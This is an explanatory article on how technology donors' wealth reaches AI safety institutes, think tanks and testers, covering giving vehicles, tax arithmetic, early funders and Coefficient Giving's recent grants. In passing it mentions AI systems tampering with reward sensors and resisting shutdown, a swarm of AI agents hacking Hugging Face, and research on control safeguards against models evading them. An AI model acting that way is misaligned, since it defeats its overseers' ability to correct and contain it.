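# How technology fortunes fund AI safety institutes, policy think tanks and safety testing

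## How does a technology fortune become an AI safety grant?

AI safety is research and policy work meant to prevent serious harm from advanced artificial intelligence, including loss of human control over AI systems and deliberate misuse of them. The companies that build these systems do some of this work, and nonprofits do much of the rest. Some nonprofits study how AI models come to behave in ways their makers did not intend, and some test new models for dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computers. Others write policy proposals and brief officials, or train people who want to enter the field.

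Few of these organisations have much to sell. A paper on how to catch a deceptive model is free to read, and the people it might protect are the general public, who don't pay for the research. Testers could charge AI companies for their work, but living on fees from the companies they test would compromise their independence. Ordinary science grants are of limited help, because governments design many of them for universities. AI Forge, a joint programme of two US government research funders, is currently inviting proposals from American universities for awards of about $1.5 million over one year, according to the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a running survey of the field's funders by Manifund, a crowdfunding platform that is itself included in the survey. Some public funding has also drawn on private money. Open Philanthropy, a private funder, provided $5 million of the $20 million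 that the US National Science Foundation put together for AI safety research in 2023 and 2024.

### The route from donor to grantee

Technology donors fill most of the gap. Their wealth usually starts out as cryptocurrency or shares in a company they founded or joined early, rather than cash. Before it can pay a researcher's salary, the donor has to move it into a legal vehicle for giving, and someone has to choose who gets it.

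Money from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, takes the longest route to a grant. He and his wife, Cari Tuna, started a foundation called Good Ventures in 2011. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy and the largest funder of AI safety, employs the staff who investigate possible grantees and direct most of the couple's money. In 2025 Coefficient made a three-year grant of $25.6 million to BlueDot Impact, a training organisation. BlueDot now makes its own grants, including awards of up to $200,000 to people changing careers to work on AI safety or biosecurity. It has raised $71 million in total, so nobody could trace a particular BlueDot grant to Moskovitz's Facebook shares.

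Staffing varies widely among the organizations that direct donors' money to grantees. Manifund counts 119 people working on grants at Coefficient, 43 of them on teams focused on AI. The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, which former BlackRock portfolio manager JueYan Zhang started in 2023, has roughly one full-time worker and gave away an estimated $15 million in 2025. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, relies on part-time evaluators whose judgements the Survival and Flourishing Fund combines using a formula.

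### Giving vehicles and their legal duties

The vehicle a donor chooses determines when they get a tax deduction, how fast the money must move and how much outsiders can learn about it. An organization's name is a poor guide to which vehicle it is. Nonprofit Issues' *Must foundation disclose donors’ names?* points out that a private foundation, a public charity and even a for-profit corporation may all call themselves a "foundation".

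A **private foundation** is a charity that usually depends on one person, family or company for its money, and it carries the heaviest duties. Each year it must distribute about 5 percent of its assets, so one with $1 billion must spend about $50 million on grants and other charitable work. A foundation whose year ends in December 2026 has until 31 December 2027 to complete that year's payout, according to *Private Foundation*, a guide from the accounting firm Frank Rimerman. *Taxes on failure to distribute income*, a page from the US Internal Revenue Service, lists the penalties as 30 percent of any shortfall and another 100 percent if the foundation does not make it up within 90 days of a notice. The foundation must also publish an annual return, Form 990-PF, which itemises its grants and lists its trustees, as the National Center for Family Philanthropy's *What is the 990-PF and who needs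 to fill one out?* explains. The names of its contributors are public too.

Some donors prefer a **limited liability company** (LLC), a private company that the donor owns and uses for giving. Because the company is not a charity, the donor gets a tax deduction only when it gives money to one, not when the donor puts money into it. In exchange, the donor keeps full control. The LLC can support a laboratory, buy shares in a start-up or pay for political work. It has no minimum payout and files no public list of grants, so outsiders rely on what the owner chooses to announce.

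A **donor-advised fund** is an account at a charity known as the sponsor. Once the donor has contributed, the sponsor has legal control of the assets, while the donor keeps what the IRS calls "advisory privileges" over grants and investments. The donor takes the tax deduction at once but may recommend grants years later. Nick Allardice and David Goldberg object to this delay in *AI is creating a new wave of philanthropists* (2026). They write that American donor-advised funds hold over $300 billion and have no legal duty to pay out any of it. They put annual payouts at around a quarter of assets, well above the 5 percent for foundations, but add that a substantial part only moves from one such fund to another. Allardice and Goldberg run the charities GiveDirectly and Founders Pledge, which would gain from faster giving. Their point about incentives still seems sound, because sponsors typically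 earn fees on the assets they hold and the donor has already had the tax benefit.

The sponsors of donor-advised funds are public charities, which broadly means that many donors support them. The IRS does not generally require public charities to name their contributors publicly. When someone gives to an AI safety charity through a donor-advised fund, the public documents of both the sponsor and the charity may therefore omit the donor's name.

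A **pooled fund** combines several donors' money and lets its managers choose the grants. The fund has the same legal duties as the organization that hosts it. A US public charity that hosts one is not subject to the 5 percent rule and may keep its donors' names private. Hosts can also be outside the US. The Astralis Foundation, a British nonprofit with a Swedish sister foundation, runs a pooled fund with "well over a dozen donors", according to Manifund, and refuses money from major AI companies and their employees.

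A **donor adviser** can recommend grants without holding any money itself. Longview Philanthropy, founded in 2018, designs giving strategies and recommends grants for people who give at least $1 million a year. One staff member says it directed more than $60 million in 2025. The donor's own foundation or fund makes the payment and must meet any reporting or payout requirements. Longview also runs pooled funds, and Coefficient Giving is expanding its advice to outside donors, so one organisation can fill several of these roles.

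### A worked example: $10 million of shares

Tax law gives donors a strong reason to donate shares instead of cash. For example, a founder with $10 million of stock that cost her almost nothing can sell it, pay the tax and donate what is left, or she can donate the stock itself.

The figures below are based on US federal rules for 2026, assuming she is single, has held the shares for more than a year, and has $40 million of other income that year, taxed at ordinary rates. We also assume that she makes no other gifts, itemises her deductions, and gives to a public charity, which could be the sponsor of a donor-advised fund. The figures exclude state tax and the relief for small-business stock, which can reduce or eliminate the tax some founders owe on a sale.

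Her income is far above the thresholds for the top tax rates, which the IRS's *Rev. Proc. 2025-32* (2025) sets for a single person at $545,500 for capital gains and $640,600 for ordinary income. The top capital gains rate is 20 percent, and a 3.8 percent tax on investment income brings it to 23.8 percent, as PG Calc's *Indexed Tax Tables for 2026* shows. A 2025 tax law also changed the charitable deduction in two ways, according to Greenberg Traurig's *New Limitations on Charitable Deductions Take Effect in 2026* (2025). Only the part of her giving that exceeds 0.5 percent of her income is deductible, and each deducted dollar saves a top-rate taxpayer at most 35 cents, down from 37.

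| | She sells and gives the rest | She gives the shares |
|---|---|---|
| Tax on the gain | $2.38 million | none |
| Charity receives | $7.62 million | $10.00 million |
| Part of the gift below the 0.5% floor | $0.25 million | $0.20 million |
| Deduction | $7.37 million | $9.80 million |
| Income tax saved by the deduction | $2.58 million | $3.43 million |

The floor is higher in the first column because the sale raises her income to $50 million. If she gives the shares instead of selling them first, the charity receives 31 percent more, because it can sell them without paying tax on the gain, and she saves about $0.85 million more on her own tax bill. The Treasury collects about $3.23 million less in total. Under the 2025 rules the gift of shares would have saved her $3.7 million, so the new law has reduced the incentive but not removed it.

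The founder's tax saving depends on her $40 million of other income. Donors can deduct gifts of appreciated shares to a public charity only up to 30 percent of a year's income, and they have five more years to deduct any excess. A founder with an income of $2 million a year could deduct $600,000 annually, or at most $3.6 million over six years, and would lose the rest of the deduction. The charity would still have its $10 million, but her tax saving would be at most about $1.26 million.

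Where a donor gives her shares matters as much as her income. According to the IRS's *Publication 526 (2025), Charitable Contributions* (2025), a donor who gives unlisted shares to most private foundations can deduct only what the shares cost her, which for this founder is next to nothing. If she gives the same shares to a donor-advised fund, she can deduct their market value. This is a large part of why these funds appeal to people whose company has not yet gone public, including the staff of AI companies. The new floor is a smaller reason to use such a fund, since, as Greenberg Traurig note, a donor can put in several years' gifts at once and spread the grants out afterwards.

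Tax law treats cryptocurrency held for more than a year much the same way when it goes to a public charity. Donors can deduct the full value of listed shares given to a private foundation, but that exception covers only stock, so crypto donors too have reason to avoid private foundations. Under IRS rules, a founder who gives voting shares but keeps the right to vote them gets no deduction.

### What the grantee receives

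Grantees usually prize **general support**, such as BlueDot's $25.6 million, because they can spend it on any of their work. An organisation with three years of general support can sign a lease, hire people on proper contracts and drop research that isn't working. A **project grant** pays for a stated piece of work, and the funder often limits what else it may cover. The Foresight Institute's latest call for AI projects, which closed in October 2026, offered typical awards of $30,000 to $100,000 and capped overhead (rent, accounting and the like) at 10 percent. Such terms give the funder a clearer idea of what its money will fund, but the grantee has to find the rest of its running costs elsewhere.

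Other support comes as **gifts in kind**. The important ones for AI safety are compute, which is the processing power needed to train, run and test AI models, and prepaid credits for using a company's models over the internet. Manifund reports that in October 2026 the chipmaker NVIDIA committed compute "valued at $250 million" over five years to British research on the safety and security of AI agents. Such a figure is hard to compare with a cash grant because it depends on the price the giver puts on its own product, and because the recipient cannot use compute to pay salaries.

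Under IRS rules, individuals can't deduct the value of services they give a charity or of property they let it use. A business, however, may be able to treat a contribution as an ordinary business expense if it expects a financial benefit, including promotional value, according to Greenberg Traurig.

Funders sometimes invest instead of giving. Coefficient Giving and Good Ventures put money into for-profit AI and biosecurity companies. They said in October 2026 that they donate the resulting shares to the Against Malaria Foundation by default, so that they have no financial stake in the AI policies they fund.

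### What public grant records miss

Coefficient Giving publishes a database of its grants, which is more than many funders do, but in autumn 2026 Manifund found that three large commitments were missing from it: $160 million to an organisation called Resolution, more than $70 million over two years to the research group Redwood Research, and $10 million for an institute that the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman is setting up. Together they come to at least $240 million, about the same as the $240.6 million total shown on the page for Coefficient's main AI fund for all 75 of its listed grants in 2026.

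Published totals also change later. The 2025 figure for a second Coefficient fund fell from $97 million to $85 million within weeks, apparently because staff re-dated or reclassified some grants.

Other funders publish much less. According to Manifund's tracking database, the Tactical Opportunities Fund has given $47 million since 2023, but Manifund could itemise only 9 percent of it. Astralis gives no totals on its website, and the best available figure, more than $60 million mobilised so far in 2026, comes from a job advertisement. The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, said in June 2026 that it was finalising over $130 million of grants for "AI resilience", but had not published a list of them by November.

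Promises and payments are also easy to confuse. By late September, the OpenAI Foundation had announced $815 million in commitments across all its programmes and had paid out nearly $200 million, according to a report by the news outlet Inside Philanthropy, cited by Manifund. A three-year grant may appear in full under the year it was awarded.

These gaps mostly make the field's funding look smaller than it is, but adding up the funders' lists overstates it by counting some money twice. Coefficient's grant to BlueDot appears in Coefficient's total, and when BlueDot passes part of it on, that money appears again among BlueDot's own 1,276 grants.

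## Which technology donors paid for the first AI safety institutes?

The first organisation concerned with the risks of very capable AI started in 2000. For roughly its first fifteen years, the field depended on small gifts from a few people who had made money in software and internet companies. Peter Thiel, one of the two best-known early backers, gave about $1.6 million over many years, less than a tenth of BlueDot's single 2025 grant. Much larger sums came after 2015 from Elon Musk, Open Philanthropy and, later, people who had bought or created cryptocurrency.

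### The Singularity Institute, later MIRI

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught writer on AI, founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in 2000 with money from Brian and Sabine Atkins. Brian Atkins had done well in web hosting during the internet boom. Yudkowsky originally planned to build an AI that could improve itself. He soon came to think such a system would probably be dangerous, and the institute began working out how to make one safe. In 2013 it became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI.

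Thiel, who co-founded the payments company PayPal, helped MIRI raise money from others by offering matching funds, which a donor promises on condition that other people give too. This suits a small charity with many modest supporters. Live Forever Club's *Thiel Foundation*, a short profile of his charity, records $100,000 of matching funds in 2006 and half of a $400,000 matching pot in 2007. MIRI's *Top Contributors*, a list last updated in April 2026, puts the Thiel Foundation's total at $1,627,000. Jaan Tallinn's total is almost the same, at $1,631,447, though that figure includes any matching money his gifts brought in.

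Other early money came from programmers and founders, according to MIRI's *Transparency and Financials*. Loren Merritt, who developed a widely used video compression library, gave $750,000. Edwin Evans, a co-founder of Linc Global, gave about $639,000. The Atkinses do not appear on the list, which covers only donors who want MIRI to recognise them, so their total isn't public.

In October 2017, Open Philanthropy recommended a grant to MIRI of $3.75 million over three years, according to its *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2017)*. That grant alone was more than twice Thiel's lifetime total. A later grant added $2.65 million over two years, according to Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2019)*, and MIRI now credits the funder with $15.9 million in all.

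Cryptocurrency donors have given at least as much. Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the Ethereum network, has given $5.4 million to MIRI, the oldest AI safety institute. An anonymous Ethereum investor who gave in 2018 and 2021 is first on MIRI's list of its largest donors since 2000, above Open Philanthropy. The list seems to be in order of size, which would make this person MIRI's largest donor, with gifts above $15.9 million.

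MIRI has moved most of its effort from mathematical research to persuading the public and governments to stop the race towards superhuman AI. It held no fundraiser between 2019 and 2025. MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* reports that individual supporters gave $1.8 million in the 2025 fundraiser, and that matching funds brought the total to $3.4 million against a goal of $6 million. Additional large donations roughly tripled its reserves. One of its largest donors is another anonymous Ethereum investor, who gave in 2026.

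### Oxford and Cambridge

Universities could offer the academic standing that the Singularity Institute lacked. The Future of Humanity Institute opened at Oxford in 2005 under the philosopher Nick Bostrom. It was part of a new school funded by James Martin, a British computer consultant who had worked at IBM and written more than a hundred textbooks. Martin's gift of about $100 million was among the largest in Oxford's history, but only a small part of it went to Bostrom's group, which studied AI as one of several threats to humanity's long-term survival. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) then brought the threat from AI to a much wider audience, including Musk.

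The institute received money from Musk in 2015 through the grant competition described below. Open Philanthropy later became its most important funder. In 2018 it recommended up to about £13.4 million over three years, much of it conditional on the institute finding people to hire.

The institute closed in April 2024, apparently not for lack of donors. According to the institute, the Faculty of Philosophy, which housed it, froze its fundraising and hiring in 2020 and decided in late 2023 not to renew the remaining staff's contracts. The university has said little publicly about why. Open Philanthropy had given the institute millions but could not override these decisions, because the university employed the staff. The institute's AI governance group had already left in 2021 to become an independent nonprofit, the Centre for the Governance of AI.

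Jaan Tallinn, whose fortune began with Skype and the file-sharing program Kazaa, played a more personal role in starting the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge. He met the philosopher Huw Price in a shared taxi in Copenhagen in 2011, and they founded the centre the next year with the astronomer Martin Rees. Tallinn gave enough money to open an office and apply for research grants. The centre, which is still open, studies engineered pandemics, climate change and nuclear war as well as AI. Foundations with no link to technology, such as the Templeton World Charity Foundation, have paid for some of its research.

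### Musk's $10 million and the 2015 grant competition

Tallinn was also one of the five founders of the Future of Life Institute, which began in the Boston area in 2014. The physicist Max Tegmark has led it since then. Its tax filings, reproduced in ProPublica's *Future Of Life Institute*, show that it started very small, with income of $201,329 in 2014 and no paid officers.

In January 2015 Elon Musk, then best known for Tesla and SpaceX, promised the Future of Life Institute $10 million for research on keeping AI beneficial. The institute used the money to run an open competition, and nearly 300 teams applied, mostly academics. On 1 July 2015 it announced grants to 37 of them, totalling about $7 million and averaging about $190,000 each. About $6 million of the total came from Musk and $1.2 million from Open Philanthropy.

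The largest award, $1.5 million, went to Bostrom for a joint Oxford and Cambridge centre on AI policy. Other winners studied how an AI system could learn what people want by watching them, how it could explain its decisions, and how soldiers could keep control of weapons that use AI. MIRI also won a grant, and it lists $412,252 in total from the institute. A second, smaller round in 2018 gave about $2 million to ten teams.

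It is hard to tell whether the institute ever received the full $10 million. According to its filings on ProPublica, contributions from all donors, including Open Philanthropy, totaled $10.4 million between 2015 and 2018. Musk may have paid somewhat less than he promised, or sent part of the money by another route, such as a donor-advised fund that made the research grants directly. The Future of Life Institute's *Finances* page credits him with seed funding for "the world's first academic grant program in AI safety" but gives no sum. The institute spent $9.4 million over those four years, which fits the announced grants plus modest running costs.

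The $7 million was small by later standards, but it mattered because it went to computer scientists at established universities. Few of them had worked on the safety of advanced AI before, and many would have been wary of applying to the Singularity Institute. One recipient was Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, who co-wrote the standard AI textbook.

In 2016 Russell started the **Center for Human-Compatible AI** at Berkeley, funded mainly by $5.6 million over five years from Open Philanthropy. The centre's central idea is that an AI system should be unsure what people want and keep learning it from their behaviour, because a system that is certain of its goal has a reason to resist correction. Open Philanthropy gave about $11 million more in 2021, over another five years. The Future of Life Institute also gave $365,000, according to Kindora's *Future of Life Institute*,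 a page compiled from tax filings. That money went through the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a charity that helps university groups with hiring and purchases. The centre remains active, and Manifund lists it among the outside organisations that the Survival and Flourishing Fund consulted on difficult grants in 2026.

### OpenAI's missing $865 million

OpenAI was the best-funded of the early nonprofits. It opened in December 2015 as a charity that would build advanced AI itself and share the results. Fortune (2015) named Musk, Thiel, Sam Altman, the LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman and the investor Jessica Livingston among its backers, along with Amazon's cloud business and the Indian company Infosys. The announced total was $1 billion, but OpenAI expected to spend only a tiny part of it in its first few years.

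OpenAI raised far less than the $1 billion it announced as its donors' intended giving. In a post written during its legal dispute with Musk, OpenAI (2024) said that Musk had wanted it to announce that figure, while Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman had planned to raise $100 million. The nonprofit raised less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from everyone else. TechStory reported a total of $133.2 million through 2021, based on the nonprofit's tax filings, or about 13 percent of the announced sum. YC Research, one of the donors named at the start, gave nothing. Altman lent the nonprofit $3.75 million and later forgave the debt.

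Musk has given smaller figures for his own share as others have checked it. He once said publicly that it was around $100 million, and later said it was about half that. *The humiliating cross-examination of Elon Musk* (Legum, 2026) reports that he testified in 2026 to having given $38 million. That is still nearly four times his gift to the Future of Life Institute.

The shortfall did little harm until OpenAI's researchers decided that they needed far more computing power. OpenAI says this happened in 2017, when work on a program that played the video game Dota led it to conclude that building human-level AI would take billions of dollars. Musk agreed, writing "This needs billions per year immediately or forget it" in one of the emails that OpenAI published and Fortune (2024) quoted. But he suspended his quarterly donations in 2017 and left the board in February 2018.

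Altman testified that this left the charity with very little cash. It set out to raise $100 million in 2018 and got just under $50 million, according to The Verge's coverage of the trial, *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle*. The coverage lists among the main donors Hoffman's foundation, the video-game executive Gabe Newell, Good Ventures, Amazon's cloud business and Alameda Research, Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency trading firm. It also lists Fidelity Charitable, a sponsor of donor-advised funds, so the trial has not revealed every donor's name. In 2019 OpenAI set up a for-profit subsidiary and turned to investors, chiefly Microsoft. The original charity is now the OpenAI Foundation.

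Musk sued in 2024, arguing that Altman and Brockman had persuaded him to give to a charity and then enriched themselves by turning it into a business. OpenAI replied that he had supported a for-profit structure when he expected to control it, and that he now ran a competitor. On 18 May 2026 a jury in Oakland took less than two hours to find against him, as Mint's *Elon Musk loses OpenAI case* reports. The jury was advisory, but the judge adopted its finding and dismissed the claims as untimely, according to Engadget's *The jury in the OpenAI case has ruled against Elon Musk*.

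The jury did not decide whether the conversion wronged the donors. The Free Press Journal's *'The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits'* explains that the time limit for suing was three years for breach of charitable trust and two for unjust enrichment. The jury decided that Musk had known enough to sue much earlier. He said he would appeal. The narrow lesson for other donors is that someone who gives to a charity because of its mission has to object soon after the mission seems to change, and would do better to put conditions in writing at the start.

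### Open Philanthropy's 2017 grant to OpenAI

People in AI safety still argue about Open Philanthropy's gift to OpenAI more than any other from this period. In March 2017, Open Philanthropy recommended $30 million in general support, paid at $10 million a year for three years. Holden Karnofsky, who ran Open Philanthropy, joined OpenAI's board as part of the arrangement and was to help oversee its safety work.

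Open Philanthropy said at the time that it expected the partnership to be worth more than the money. It also disclosed close personal ties to OpenAI that created a conflict of interest. Two of its technical advisers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, worked at OpenAI. Karnofsky was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela and shared a house with both men.

Critics say that a fund concerned about AI risk helped to build one of the companies that now create it. They argue that the grant showed that people worried about safety approved of OpenAI, which made it easier to recruit researchers who shared the worry, and that OpenAI's later success pushed its rivals to move faster. The grant was large for the time. Its $30 million is between a fifth and a quarter of everything the nonprofit ever raised, and one $10 million instalment would have been about a fifth of the nonprofit's income in 2018, a lean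 year.

Defenders answer that OpenAI would have gone ahead anyway. Investors put in far more than $30 million from 2019 onwards, and the founders were already trying to raise billions in 2017. A board seat gave someone outside the company a vote on how it handled safety when no law gave outsiders any say. OpenAI also did useful safety research in those years, including early work on training AI systems from human judgements of their answers.

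The argument about influence is harder to settle. Karnofsky left the board in 2021, the year Daniela Amodei, by then his wife, co-founded the rival company Anthropic. Helen Toner, a former Open Philanthropy employee who had moved to Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, joined the board that year. In November 2023 she and three other directors dismissed Altman, but staff and investors forced his return within days. The board that Open Philanthropy had helped to shape could therefore act against management but could not enforce its decision. This is evidence that the grant failed to provide the main benefit the funder hoped to buy. It is weaker evidence that the grant did harm, because nobody can say how OpenAI would have developed with different donors and directors.

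### Buterin's gift to the Future of Life Institute

While OpenAI was turning to investors, the Future of Life Institute remained small, taking in about $482,000 in 2020. In 2021 it received $670.5 million in contributions, almost all of it in cryptocurrency from Buterin.

Buterin received much of that fortune as an unsolicited gift. Fortune (2021) reports that the anonymous founder of Shiba Inu, a joke currency, sent him half of all the coins in 2020, expecting him never to sell them. In May 2021 Buterin began giving them away, and the price fell 33 percent after he gave a tenth of the available coins to a Covid relief fund for India. The Future of Life Institute held the same kind of asset and faced the same problem, because nobody can sell such a large share of a thinly traded currency at the price quoted on the day of the gift.

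The gift's real value can be estimated from the institute's 2021 return, which Intellispect sets out line by line, and the Future of Life Institute's 2022 accounts.

| | $ million |
|---|---|
| Non-cash gifts, as valued on receipt in 2021 | 665.9 |
| Loss on sales of assets, 2021 | −123.6 |
| Loss on investments, 2022 | −150.8 |
| Left for charitable use, before other income | 391.5 |

By this estimate, the gift yielded about $390 million, or 59 percent of its headline value. The figure is approximate because the 2022 losses include price falls on assets the institute had not yet sold, and because some of the non-cash gifts may have come from other people. The gift would still be one of the largest donations any AI safety organisation has received.

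In 2022 the institute gave out $372.7 million in grants and ended the year with $11.6 million. Kindora lists a grant of $162.6 million to set up the Lightcone Foundation, a related charity in Nevada, and one of $25 million for another related charity, the Future of Life Foundation. Kindora's dates for these grants are unreliable, but Siviq lists $163.3 million in revenue for the Lightcone Foundation in 2022, so the larger grant was almost certainly made that year. (The Lightcone Foundation is unrelated to Lightcone Commons, a grant-making platform launched in 2026.) About $185 million of the 2022 grants went to other recipients, and Kindora's list accounts for little of it.

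Lightcone now acts as the Future of Life Institute's endowment. The institute's *Financial Statements* for 2025 show that it received $45.2 million from Lightcone that year, and that a single donor provided 99 percent of its revenue. The institute itself held only $4.3 million at the end of the year. Lightcone had $174.4 million in the latest return that Kindora summarises, apparently for 2024. At the institute's 2025 rate of spending, that would last a little under four years without investment gains.

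That spending rose from $17.4 million in 2024 to $46.2 million in 2025, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Audited Financial Statements*. Grants to other charities went from $7.3 million to $26.7 million, and media and outreach costs tripled to $5.8 million. The institute once ran a research competition, and it now also spends heavily on changing public opinion and policy.

The institute funds fellowships in Buterin's name for doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers working on AI safety. Kindora's list of its grants includes $1.5 million for the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI and $750,000 for the Federation of American Scientists to study how AI affects global risks. The institute has also supported Encode, which campaigns for AI laws, and Tarbell, which supports journalists who cover AI. Some of its grants have little to do with AI, including funding for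 university research on the consequences of nuclear war and $1.1 million to launch Wise Ancestors, a biodiversity conservation project. The institute's executive director sits on the boards of both Wise Ancestors and Lightcone, according to the 2025 statements.

The Future of Life Institute says that Buterin has no formal or informal role in its decisions and that his gift came without conditions. Buterin, its largest donor, cannot take the money back, so the institute depends on him less than a charity depends on a funder it must ask for a new grant every two or three years. The institute can also afford to turn money down, and it refuses donations from any company that is trying to build human-level AI. It names SpaceXAI, the company of its first large donor, as one of these companies.

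## Why does most of the money come from so few donors?

Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna provide most of the philanthropic money for AI safety. In 2025 Coefficient Giving, which directs most of the couple's giving, accounted for roughly 72 percent of the money from the field's main funders. The couple began funding AI safety in 2015, when few other rich people took the subject seriously, and they already had researchers looking for things to fund. Other large donors did not stay. Musk turned to building AI, and a fund that Sam Bankman-Fried launched in 2022 collapsed within nine months.

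### From GiveWell to Coefficient Giving

Tuna left her reporting job at the Wall Street Journal in 2010 to work out how to give away the fortune Moskovitz had made at Facebook. In *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*, a 2026 interview with Stanford University's philanthropy centre Stanford PACS, she recalls that most people advised the couple to follow their passions. The advice didn't help much, because they had no particular cause in mind and wanted to know where their money would do the most good.

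Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld founded the charity evaluator GiveWell in 2007, and Cari Tuna joined its board in April 2011. Later that year, Good Ventures gave money to GiveWell's two top recommendations, according to *Guest post from Cari Tuna*. The Against Malaria Foundation got $500,000, and the Schistosomiasis Control Initiative got half as much.

In June 2012 GiveWell and Good Ventures agreed to "act as a single team" where their interests overlapped. Karnofsky (2012) explained in *GiveWell and Good Ventures* that the two organisations kept one list of priorities and divided the research between them. If someone brought Tuna a proposal in an area GiveWell managed, she passed it on instead of assessing it herself. Each organisation still controlled its own money, and either could act independently if they disagreed.

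The joint project began as GiveWell Labs, later became Open Philanthropy, and separated from GiveWell in June 2017 (GiveWell, 2017). Tuna now chairs it and still sits on GiveWell's board, and Hassenfeld sits on Open Philanthropy's board. Good Ventures has no staff of its own. In November 2025, Open Philanthropy changed its name to Coefficient Giving because it wanted to work for many donors instead of mainly one couple (Coefficient Giving, 2025). By September 2026 it had given away $7 billion across all its causes, most of it from Moskovitz and Tuna, according to *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026).

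### Why Open Philanthropy chose AI

GiveWell's staff knew about the AI risk argument for years before acting on it. They spoke to the Singularity Institute and to Jaan Tallinn in 2011, partly because GiveWell's readers were interested in the institute, according to Coefficient Giving's *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Karnofsky published a long critique of the institute in 2012. Open Philanthropy began its funding by contributing to the Future of Life Institute's 2015 competition, and the next year Karnofsky announced that AI would be a major priority.

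Open Philanthropy judged causes on three criteria: how much was at stake, how little others were doing, and whether more money could help. In *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Karnofsky put the chance of "transformative AI" within 20 years at 10 percent or more, meaning AI that would change the world at least as much as the industrial revolution had. He expected most of its effects to be good and thought a catastrophic accident was unlikely overall. But he judged the stakes by expected value, which multiplies the size of an outcome by its probability. Even at a 10 percent chance, he thought AI mattered more than anything in Open Philanthropy's programme on US policy.

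The second criterion was easy to meet. Musk had paid for most of the 2015 competition, but he was now putting his time and much of his money into OpenAI. Karnofsky knew of no other private funder on that scale. Universities gave AI researchers little reason to work on long-term risks.

Karnofsky had mainly doubted whether money could help, because transformative AI might be more than a century away and its builders might use methods so different that research done in 2016 would be useless to them. He changed his mind partly because current methods were more likely to be relevant if such AI did arrive within 20 years. He had also talked to researchers who described technical problems they could already work on. One was that a system trained to earn a reward might learn to tamper with the sensor that records it, and then resist being switched off.

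He thought it would be easy to do harm. He wrote that publicity about AI risk had already led to some inaccurate reporting and could bring premature regulation. He described the decision as a bet, in line with Open Philanthropy's policy of accepting many failures in return for a few large successes.

A few staff members who believed in AI safety pushed for the funding, and the couple trusted them enough to provide it. Tuna told Stanford PACS that her heart was in global health for most of her time in philanthropy, and that she "didn't fully feel the urgency" about AI that her colleagues did. Alexander Berger, who now runs Coefficient, was also sceptical at first. This reliance on staff helps explain why so few other fortunes went the same way. Even an open-minded billionaire would have needed advisers who had studied the subject, and in 2016 there were hardly any to hire.

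### From $168 million to more than $1 billion

Coefficient committed $168 million in 2024 to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding (recruiting and training people for the field). It committed $351 million in 2025 and expects to pass $1 billion in 2026, according to Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*. In August 2026 alone it committed $352 million, slightly more than in all of 2025. Smith reports that Coefficient is on track to give about $2 billion across all causes this year, so AI safety now accounts for about half of its giving.

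Even Coefficient Giving seems not to have expected this. In March, its CEO, Berger, warned in the *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) that its AI giving might not increase dramatically in 2026. He wanted some teams to spend time helping create new organisations, which would use little money at first but could absorb much more in 2027 and 2028.

By September Coefficient was giving two main reasons for going faster. Its staff had come to think that transformative AI might arrive within a few years. They also expected new donors, many with fortunes from AI companies, and wanted organisations to be ready to use the money. Charities need time to hire and plan, so Coefficient argues that a dollar a charity receives now is worth more than one it receives in two years.

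Coefficient's largest AI safety grant so far is $160 million to Resolution, a new organisation led by Geoffrey Irving, formerly chief scientist at the UK AI Security Institute. Resolution will work on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Coefficient says the money will help Irving do rigorous alignment research at a larger scale.

Redwood Research is receiving more than $70 million over two years. It is best known for its work on AI control, the search for safeguards that would still hold if a model tried to get around them. It had already received $36 million from Coefficient in November 2025, according to Smith. In 2026 OpenAI brought in Redwood to help analyse how a swarm of AI agents had hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. Berger says that organisations like Redwood "clearly would not exist without philanthropic support".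 He has an interest in saying so, but it is hard to see who else would have paid for several years of research on a problem that AI companies did not yet have.

Epoch AI, which publishes data on AI progress, is receiving $68 million over three years, more than double what Coefficient gave it in the previous four years. It is roughly tripling its capacity and adding work on the economics of AI. Kairos, which trains new researchers and supports university groups, raised $50 million from Coefficient for two years. It has grown from three staff in January 2026 to 12.

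These four grants total about $348 million. Much of the money pays for people and computing power, and Coefficient has encouraged grantees to budget more for both. Berger says some of the people Coefficient itself tries to recruit could earn millions of dollars a year at AI companies.

Epoch's grant averages about $23 million a year over its term, and Redwood's averages a little over $35 million. Spending on AI safety will therefore rise more slowly than Coefficient's commitments, and could stay high for a while even if Coefficient made fewer grants in 2027.

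### Coefficient's share of the field

The figures below come from Manifund's bulletin as of 1 November 2026. They are in millions of dollars, and many are estimates.

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Coefficient Giving | 409 | 1,000 |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 250 |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 200 |
| Macroscopic | 30 | 100 |
| Astralis Foundation | not given | 100 |
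| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 35 | 64 |
| Lightcone Commons | 0 | 45 |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | 15 | 40 |
| Schmidt Sciences | 10 | 20 |
| BlueDot Impact | 0 | 11 |
| GTR AI Safety Fund | not given | 10 |
| Manifund | 6 | 8 |
| Transformative AI Fund | 1.2 | 4 |
| **Total** | **566** | **1,852** |

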